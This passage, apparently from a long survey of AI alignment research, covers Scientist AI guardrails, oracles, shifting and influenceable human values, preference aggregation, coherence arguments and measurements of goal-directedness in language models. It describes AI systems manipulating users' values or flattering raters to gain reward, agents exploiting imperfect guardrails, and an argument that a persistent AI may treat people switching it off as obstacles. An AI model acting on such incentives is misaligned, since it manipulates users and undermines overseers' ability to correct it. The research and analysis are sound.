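When several numbers satisfy this, the scaffold picks one by a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm. Sometimes no number satisfies it. For example, if a restaurant fills up only when the system predicts a quiet evening, releasing any confident forecast makes it false, and the scaffold has to release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition.

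This prevents the predictor from using the choice to serve a hidden goal, but somebody still has to choose. In the election example, a rule that picks the less harmful forecast would also decide who becomes president. Refusing to answer seems better there, and the guardrail allows refusal if the designers count deciding an election as a harm.

A counterfactual oracle, described in Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 paper on oracles, avoids the choice by answering as if it expected nobody to read its answer. It therefore has nothing to gain by influencing readers. In the election, it would report 60%. But once people read that forecast, A's chance is 90%, so the forecast is no longer accurate. Counterfactual answers are therefore best for questions where announcing the answer has little effect on the outcome, such as tomorrow's weather. Scientist AI could give them too, since its guardrail already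 compares releasing an answer with staying silent.

Bengio and colleagues were inspired by work on cutting the link between an oracle's answers and their effects. Earlier researchers mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to prevent preferences from forming during training.

### Deciding what counts as a fact

The design relies on separating claims from facts, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for this step, not a finished method. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that language models could label the data with some human oversight, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. If the labeller is biased, the predictor could learn its errors as facts.

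Even the published examples are inconsistent about which statements count as factual. The paper reserves factual syntax for measurements, computations and proofs, and treats published scientific theories as claims. But LawZero's article lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although scientists inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. That example is harmless because the evidence is overwhelming, but if a labeller applied the same standard to a disputed theory in economics, the predictor would always have to treat the theory as true.

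The paper's cautious rule, to record nearly everything as a claim, reduces this danger but creates another, because the predictor would then see no facts at all on many subjects. Bengio mentions what people want as one of them. The data might include a traveller's bookings and complaints, but never a measurement of what an hour is worth to them. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to infer such things anyway, because a single fact can explain many claims more simply than a separate explanation for each. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents gives a reason to doubt this, because the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may get their values wrong. On moral questions, Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the predictor will converge to the truth.

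Researchers could test parts of this by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers when they paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether it distinguishes "a doctor said the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe".

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A loop like Tallinn's can turn the predictor into an agent by carrying out whichever action the predictor rates as most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio wants to build such an agent because customers demand agents, and he wants the same predictor to check each action for harm.

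A search for effective actions could also find actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. Bengio agrees that a separately trained agent could exploit an imperfect guardrail. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, having it estimate its own uncertainty, and not optimising actions where that uncertainty is high. This would help with errors that the network marks as uncertain, but not with those it makes with high confidence.

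Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent. The 2026 paper doesn't prove this, and LawZero describes agents as a current research direction. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the paper, argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. That is plausible for the agent Bengio wants to build, but it doesn't apply to a predictor that only answers questions or vetoes actions.

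A commenter on a forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that even a bare predictor, if it is good at forming hypotheses, will form some about itself, and that the equivalent of lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. The first claim holds for the newer design, because its predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The design's safety therefore depends on the predictor not being rewarded for those effects, rather than on it being unaware of itself.

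### Competing with systems trained on results

Bengio expects training Scientist AI to cost about as much as training current models of the same size, because it can use the same network designs and raw data. He also thinks its structured reasoning could make it more capable. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the total computing cost, though he believes a smaller one may be enough because it only has to predict harm.

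Training on rewards for results may still produce skills that a fixed dataset can't. Older language models had learned a lot about websites but used them poorly until developers trained them to act. Bengio replies that a predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. It can also estimate which experiment would be most informative, and the scaffold can run it if it seems safe. But AlphaGo became superhuman partly by exploring positions missing from human games. Scientist AI would have to gather such experience in rounds and train again after each, which is likely to be slower.

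Speed matters because agents already have a commercial advantage. According to Wiblin, critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late. When he interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, a tiny fraction of the leading AI companies' budgets. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system.

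The 2026 paper contains no experiments. LawZero has published one on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether models can tell they are being trained, but the experiment didn't test the predictor. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to continue training stronger existing models on the new objective. He hopes both will become more honest without losing ability. Continuing to train existing models is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch.

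In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for existing models. Researchers could test the guardrail against a monitor made from an ordinary language model of the same size by counting the harmful actions each lets through.

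## Whether what users value can be written as one unchanging function

People change their minds, sometimes because of the software they use. They are also sometimes unable to rank two options, and they disagree with one another. A direct objective nevertheless treats human values as constant, because a programmer writes them down once. An assistance game also keeps the human's values constant, so the assistant can learn them but never alter them.

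### A season of suggestions

Suppose a traveller values a train journey at 10 and a week at a resort at 4. The travel assistant can leave those values as they are and book the train. Or it can send the traveller pictures of resorts for a few months, which changes the values to 2 for the train and 12 for the resort, and then book the resort.

If the assistant judges outcomes by the values the traveller starts with, it should leave the traveller alone, which scores 10, rather than send the pictures, which scores 4. If it judges each outcome by the values the traveller holds at the end, it should send the pictures, which then scores 12. Leaving the traveller alone still scores 10, because the traveller ends up with the train and the old values. An instruction to maximise "whatever the traveller values" doesn't specify which comparison to use.

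*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by letting an AI's actions change a person's reward function as well as the world. It calls a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The traveller's case is ambiguous because the first values favour the train and the later ones favour the resort. The paper compares eight objectives an AI could have. Under each one, the AI would advise the traveller as follows.

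| Objective | Advice in the traveller's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: score everything by the starting values | Leave alone | Can lock people into old values |
| Real-time: score each moment by the values held then | Send pictures | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final: score everything by the values held at the end | Send pictures | Ignores every earlier objection |
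| Natural shifts: use the values the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone, if the values would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained: real-time, but without altering how values develop | Leave alone | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic: consider only the next step | Depends on whether the pictures please the traveller now | Can still manipulate for a quick gain |
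| Privileged: use one set of values the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD: act only if no reachable values rate the result below inaction | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the more manipulative objectives. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses something like the real-time objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them, which rewards flattery. The comparison is simplified, but it explains why a system could learn to influence people without anyone intending it.

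They also prove a result for cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system with the real-time objective that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. Each of the traveller's trips is worth 2 points more after the change, so if the pictures cause 30 points of annoyance, the gain exceeds the annoyance once the assistant counts more than 15 trips.

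Shortening the horizon would remove this incentive but can create others. For example, a system with a short horizon is rewarded for the clicks that clickbait gets, but not penalized for the trust it loses later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons in the project that Branwen describes partly to avoid clickbait.

Scoring outcomes by the user's original values can also harm the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that goes by his original values would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

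The hardest pair of examples involves Bob and Diana. An AI can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once he believes them, he will rate being shown them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. Her ratings match Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can recommend both.

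The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values. If the traveller's starting values have weight w and the final ones 1 − w, sending the pictures is worth

4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w,

and leaving the traveller alone is worth 10, since the values then never change. The pictures win if w is below 1/4. This includes the first two comparisons as the cases w = 1 and w = 0, but someone has to choose w. The calculation also assumes that both sets of values use the same scale. If the later values were 1 and 6 instead of 2 and 12, the traveller would make exactly the same choices, yet the pictures would never win.

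### How much AI systems already change what people want

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. A random draw then decided which one they got. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

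This isn't necessarily manipulation, since participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and some of them probably just learned something from trying it. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus, although the prompt named no values and told the model to leave the recommendation to the participant. A tool that only gives advice can therefore change its users' values too.

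*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and may ignore other changes. A judgement that people reach after considering all the information should count for more than a random fluctuation. To apply this distinction, the system needs information about why a preference changed. The distinction works well when someone has learned a fact, such as that resorts are quieter than they thought, but it gives no answer when a person's taste drifts and neither the old nor the new taste is better informed.

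An assistant could avoid all this by holding users to what they valued before, but that has a cost. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances keep changing. At each step, a user's values move a fraction w of the way towards those that suit the circumstances, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of the user. That picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. If the circumstances shift by v per step, and we leave out other people and random changes, these rules imply that the user's values settle at a distance of

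v × (1 + α/λ) / w

behind the circumstances. With v = 1 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant trails by 10. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 increases this to 30, while one that updates its picture ten times as fast increases it only to 12.

The model assumes that some values suit the circumstances best and that assistants pull people back towards their past values. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study moved towards new values instead, so lock-in is only one possible danger.

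Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change people and try to set limits. Their system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints. It may not bring the person's immediate wants into conflict with their goals and values, or produce a result they reject at the end. It may not shift their preferences too far from a baseline, or too quickly, or add to their factual errors. When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

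Requiring people to endorse the result at the end would allow the season of pictures, because the traveller ends up loving resorts. The limit on shifts could prevent it, since both values move by 8 points. But a limit strict enough to do that might also stop an assistant from helping someone overcome an addiction. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is the wrong test in such cases, and that people have to decide which changes count as improvements.

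A fixed function can still accommodate values that change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score a history of events and values, an ordinary unchanging reward function can express that choice, provided the program records the whole history and gives the reward at the end. The function could, for example, favour the traveller's new values only if the traveller acquired them by trying both kinds of holiday. But the instruction "whatever users value" is incomplete until the designer adds a rule about which changes count. Asking the users doesn't fully settle that rule, because their opinions about how they want to change can also change.

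### Options that people cannot rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly against using preferences as the target of alignment. One of its examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra 100 euros for emigrating would decide the matter, but for many people it wouldn't.

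A person may have no preference between staying and emigrating, and still have none after one option is made slightly better. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two options equal numbers, and any bonus would then break the tie. A set of functions can represent it, if the person prefers one option only when every function in the set agrees. For example, if one function gives staying 10 and emigrating 6, and another gives them 5 and 9, adding a point to either option still leaves the functions ranking them differently, so the person still prefers neither.

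Some decision theorists reply that people with such gaps can lose out for nothing. Suppose a traveller has a voucher for a train journey with breakfast, can't rank it against one for a resort, and agrees to swap. The traveller also can't rank the resort against the same journey without breakfast, and agrees to swap again. The traveller has now given up breakfast for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the traveller need only refuse any option worse than one already turned down. This seems right, so people can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking, though they must remember earlier offers.

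A better defence of utility functions is that an assistant has to do something even when its user has no preference. A function is a compact way to decide, and it gives answers in situations nobody has considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this, and accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning travel or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade comfort against time or quality against cost. It is therefore reasonable for the flight formula to put euros and hours on one scale, though the formula has other faults. The objection is stronger for an assistant that advises on careers, because it could keep steering someone towards the highest-scoring career before that person had formed any preference.

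Defenders of a fixed function can also account for preferences that depend on context. A traveller who wants a resort after a hard month and a train trip otherwise is consistent if the function takes into account how hard the month was. But an assistant that adds up its scores across contexts has a reason to influence which context it is in. If it earns 9 points for planning a business trip and 5 for a family holiday, it can raise its total by persuading the traveller to ask for business trips.

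The deepest problem is that some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people favoured a medical treatment more after reading its survival rate than after reading its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. People's preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In such cases, an assistant that asks questions to learn the user's values partly creates the answers it gets.

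Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role instead of maximising the user's preferences. A good assistant helps with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better, and lets people's values develop without manipulating them. They point out that developers already train chatbots partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

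This is a sensible target for a general assistant, but it doesn't eliminate fixed functions. If developers train a network to score how well answers meet the standard, and then optimise for that score, the network is again a proxy that the assistant can exploit. Because people's preferences have gaps, no single function can represent them exactly. An approximation is good enough for choosing flights, but for a choice between countries, the assistant should show the user where the functions in its set disagree and leave the decision to them.

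### What a sum of rewards leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually also requires the utility of a sequence of events to be the sum of the rewards for its steps. Suppose a traveller wants to fly out and back with the same airline, X or Y, and doesn't care which. Let r(X) and r(Y) be the rewards for returning with each airline. Then r(X) must be greater than r(Y) if the traveller flew out with X, and r(Y) must be greater than r(X) if the traveller flew out with Y. No rewards satisfy both conditions if the reward for the return flight doesn't depend on the outward one.

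Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of keeping a promise. A system can reward this only if its description of the present includes the promise. They cite work by David Abel, Michael Bowling and others that formally states this requirement. Other researchers argue that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish is a matter of maximising reward. The two positions are compatible if the description of the present contains everything relevant about the past.

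The traveller's programmer can therefore solve the problem by recording the outward airline. In general, though, the record can become very large, since twenty choices between two options already produce more than a million possible histories. A fixed function is still possible, but it is more complicated. Recording the past doesn't help with options that people can't rank, because a function that gives each option a single total still ranks every pair.

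### One assistant for many people

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, share the travel assistant. Ana values the train at 10 and the resort at 4, and Ben values them at 3 and 5. Adding their values gives 13 for the train and 9 for the resort.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports this kind of addition. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It also assumes that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the group does as well. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

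U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Roughly, unanimity makes the group's utility depend only on the individual utilities. Since the group's utility and the individual utilities all average over chance in the same way, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

People can reject the assumptions. If Ana and Ben disagree about the weather, both may welcome a bet on it because each expects to win, but their agreement to bet shows only that at least one of them is misjudging the odds. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the sum ignores fairness. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 1 from the train and 0 from the resort, and Ben the reverse. With equal weights, tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as giving Ana her way, yet many people would prefer the coin. A defender of the sum could count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, but this again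 makes the function more complicated.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, may seem to rule out any such function. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
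- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking, as with the three services that voted on flights. But Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Harsanyi's sum also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't show that every voting rule is bad, since a group may be willing to give up one of the conditions.

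In current AI training, which of two options ranks higher can depend on whether a third is included. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recent work shows that when developers pool comparisons from many raters, reinforcement learning from human feedback is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose three raters rank the flights A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 6, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, which nobody ranked first, A would have beaten B by three votes to two.

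Harsanyi's sum avoids this problem but requires comparing how strongly different people prefer things. Ben's numbers represent his choices just as well if we multiply them by ten. The train then scores 10 + 30 = 40 and the resort 4 + 50 = 54, so the assistant changes its booking although nobody's preferences have changed. The assistant could rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, but then a mild preference would count as much as a desperate one. Ben could also exaggerate his preferences if he knew how the assistant added up the scores.

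These comparisons are sometimes possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that if one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness should count for more than the inconvenience. But this is a moral judgement that the utility functions don't contain. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who doesn't know which person they will be. Even then, equal weights are meaningful only once someone has put the functions on a common scale.

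The assistant's bookings also affect people who don't use it, such as residents who live under a flight path. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. The copyright holders might still deserve a veto. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, averaging their judgements will teach the system to ignore it, so developers might give more weight to the judgements of the people it harms. A fixed function can include vetoes or unequal weights, provided someone has decided who gets them.

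Having many users therefore doesn't rule out a fixed function either, but it makes choosing one partly political. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer able to build an AI for all of humanity would have the incentive to make it impartial. They prefer many systems with limited roles, each following norms that the people it affects can agree on. Agreeing on norms is much easier for a travel assistant, where Ana and Ben can take turns choosing the holiday, than for a single system that tries to add up the values of everyone alive.

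## Whether trained AI systems act as maximisers of a fixed goal

A programmer built the travel assistant to maximise its utility function, but nobody writes such a function for a language model. Developers instead adjust billions of numerical weights until the model's output scores well in training, and the finished model may or may not pursue a particular goal. The worries about shutdown and flawed objectives are most serious for a system that keeps one goal and searches hard for the best way to achieve it. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable AI will come to resemble such a system, and researchers have begun to test how closely language models already resemble one.

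### Three pence for the same apple

According to the coherence argument, an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function can end up paying for nothing, and a capable AI would avoid this. Omohundro used the argument in his example of the traveller who pays to go round in a circle, and Yudkowsky developed it further. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales states the argument precisely in order to criticise it, using the example of an agent that trades fruit and vegetables.

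The agent starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again and is three pence poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump, because a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money.

An agent that gives each item a fixed utility can't fall into this trap. Let a, b and c be the utilities of the apple, banana and carrot, and let e be the utility of a penny. The agent makes all three trades only if

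b − e > a, c − e > b and a − e > c.

Adding these up gives a + b + c − 3e > a + b + c, which is impossible if a penny has positive value.

Circular preferences violate transitivity, one of four axioms behind expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
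- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when that chance is large enough.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent that satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory behaves as if it maximised expected utility. So if violating any axiom exposed an agent to a sure loss, and capable AI systems avoided sure losses, they would all behave like maximisers. Even then, the utility function that fits a system's behaviour might not be what produces that behaviour.

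### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent considers some disaster so terrible that it will pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. This may be foolish, but the penny buys a little safety, so the agent's loss isn't guaranteed. Philosophers also dispute the money pump for completeness, because an agent can escape it by remembering what it has already turned down. These gaps alone don't defeat the argument, since one could treat continuity as a simplifying assumption.

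A more serious problem is that capable agents may tolerate such flaws. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, as it did for the three services that voted on flights. Yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. Anyone who wants to exploit an agent usually has easier methods than a money pump, such as lying about the goods, and these also work on perfect maximisers.

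Developers may also gain more by teaching a system about financial markets than by removing its last inconsistencies. Nobody can maximise exactly in a detailed world, because even 100 yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, which is too many to compare.

An AI with circular preferences may not prefer a successor without them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would give something up to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

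Bales concludes that competition and training may push AI systems towards behaving more like maximisers, especially in situations that come up often or where people try to exploit the systems. This prediction is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that every capable AI will be a maximiser.

### Any behaviour fits some function

Even the stronger claim would tell us little by itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales shows that this is true even of the agent in the money pump, because its utilities may depend on the time. Suppose that having a banana is worth 2 on Monday, a carrot 2 on Tuesday and an apple 2 on Wednesday, that each penny is worth 1, and that everything else is worth 0. An agent that pays a penny to make one trade each day scores 6 − 3 = 3, whereas one that keeps its apple throughout scores 2,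 so paying for the trades gives the agent more utility.

To rule this out, we have to restrict the utility function, for example by requiring that the value of fruit stay the same from day to day. Bales suggests that researchers could look for realistic restrictions by studying current training methods, or by assuming that systems tend to have simple utility functions. But this requires knowing something about the AI's goals in advance, which the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

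The restriction also matters for safety. An AI that gets a point for every game of chess it ever wins has reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. An AI whose only goal is to answer the present question in an approved way has no such reasons, yet it can still satisfy all four axioms. We therefore can't tell from coherence which of the two training will produce.

### A goal wrapped around a planner

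The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges another common assumption, that an advanced AI will have an outer loop with a single goal that never changes. In this picture, the loop uses the AI's abilities to plan and reason as tools. nostalgebraist calls such a system a wrapper-mind and asks why training would create one.

Humans are the only known example of human-level intelligence, and they don't maximise a fixed goal. A child who loves spaceships may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and may be glad of the change. A wrapper-mind, which does maximise a fixed goal, would gain the physicist's understanding but still use it to serve the child's idea of spaceships. An AI without a fixed goal might doubt its values, and people might be able to change its mind by arguing with it.

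A system that already has a fixed goal has a reason to protect it, but this doesn't explain how the system got the goal. nostalgebraist also mentions AlphaGo, whose developers deliberately built a search for winning moves around its network. The network plays well without that search, so the search isn't necessary for skill.

One reply is that goals that change over time interfere with each other. Suppose the travel assistant minimises the fare on weekdays and the travel time at weekends. On Friday it books C for 150 euros. On Saturday it pays a 60-euro fee to switch to B, and on Monday it pays another 60 euros to switch back to C. The traveller gets a fourteen-hour flight for 270 euros, including fees. If the assistant had booked A and kept it, the traveller would have had a ten-hour journey for 200 euros, which is both faster and cheaper. A system that can modify itself would therefore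 have a reason to settle on one compromise goal.

This argument is good when goals alternate and compete for the same resources. It is weaker when one goal grows out of another, as with the child who becomes a physicist, because the later self need not undo anything the earlier one did. The argument also applies only if the system foresees the conflict and can bind its future behaviour.

Others reply that an AI with shifting goals would still want resources and influence, so assuming a fixed goal only simplifies the analysis. That seems right for resources but is less clear for resistance to correction, because a system that regards its goals as open to revision has less reason to defend its current ones. An AI with shifting goals might also deliberately build a wrapper-mind to manage its affairs efficiently, much as Armstrong's planning tool might recommend building an agent.

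Some commenters go further than nostalgebraist and argue that training produces many values, each active in particular situations. On this view, an AI's values can partly overlap with people's, and small differences need not be disastrous. If these commenters are right, a system's apparent goals should change with the setting, which is testable.

### Persistence and long tasks

Nate Soares argues that succeeding at long tasks and persistently wanting something are more or less the same thing. By wanting, he means continuing to steer towards a result despite obstacles, and he makes no claim about feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to fit one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

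Soares expects any AI that can finish a large engineering project to be good at returning to its target, because such projects run into many unexpected problems and an AI that changed direction after each one wouldn't finish. He doesn't expect that target to be the one its developers trained it on. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having children but gave them desires for things like food and company, which stopped leading reliably to children once humans invented contraception. Soares warns that a system built to overcome obstacles may treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

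His argument shows that a capable agent must keep its aim for the length of a job, but not that it keeps any aim from one job to the next. An agent can spend eleven hours on a research paper, work around every error and then drop the subject. But if a company gives it a ten-year job, this distinction matters much less, because the job is itself a long-lasting goal.

### How to measure goal-directedness

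In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time.

1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 1/2. Its average log probability is ln(1/2) = −0.69.
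2. The goal gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer assumes that the mouse chooses each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where a higher β means fewer mistakes.
3. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse will choose the cheese 2/(2 + ½) = 80% of the time.
4. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
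5. The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the best possible player's goal-directedness score fell, because many other ways of moving would also have reached the target.

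They also prove a result about long-term goals. Suppose an agent's actions today affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. If the agent is goal-directed towards some outcome next week, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state. Testers may therefore be able to find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome, though they won't necessarily learn what the goal is.

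The score depends heavily on which results the observer considers. If the observer allows any utility function over a system's own actions, every system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score. A language model would then seem to perfectly pursue the goal of producing whatever text it produces. If the observer overlooks the result that a system pursues, the system's score can be misleadingly low.

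### Whether the goal is in the eye of the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want cheese in general, that particular piece, or anything that relieves its hunger, and all three goals can predict the same run. The usual methods also assume a single agent. If two mice are watching each other, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, so an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do. This calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of choices grows.

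Examining a system's internals may not reveal whether it maximises a fixed goal, because two systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone.

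They are right that a goal needs a description and that somebody has to choose one. But an experimenter can swap the cheese for other food, or feed the mouse first, and the three descriptions then predict different behaviour. To assess the risk from an AI, we only need to know which description keeps predicting its behaviour correctly in new situations, such as when someone tries to switch it off. The failed classifier is limited evidence about inspection in general, because it used only the raw weights of simple networks. Researchers can also study a network's activity while it works on a task.

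### How hard language models pursue a given goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18. If the model builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it scores 2/3. The researchers estimate the height that full use of its abilities would give by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

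Researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025. A model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a typical error of 10%. Models took many readings when measuring was the whole task, but every model took fewer when it was the first step in building a tower, and most then built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and went on without doing so.

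A maximiser of tower height would have kept measuring. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have been balancing height against habits from training, such as finishing quickly. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. Each model scored similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general trait. But these models are now old, and agents that work on a project for hours probably have much less of this tendency to stop early.

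In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, could find its way through a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

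A planner that aimed only to reach the goal would ignore the useless key. The model seems partly to follow a learned association, since keys in stories and games are usually worth having. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, so it wasn't just repeating memorised routes. The researchers could recover a rough map, the goal's location and plans several moves long from the model's internal activity. This is evidence that the model represents the goal it is working on, but the goal came from the prompt and lasted only for that task.

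### Whether models' choices fit a utility function

Other researchers look for preferences that nobody put in the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted that a model would choose x over y with probability

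Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the prediction is about 84%.

The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models better. If a model chose by tossing a coin for each pair, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the fruit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the networks compute something like them.

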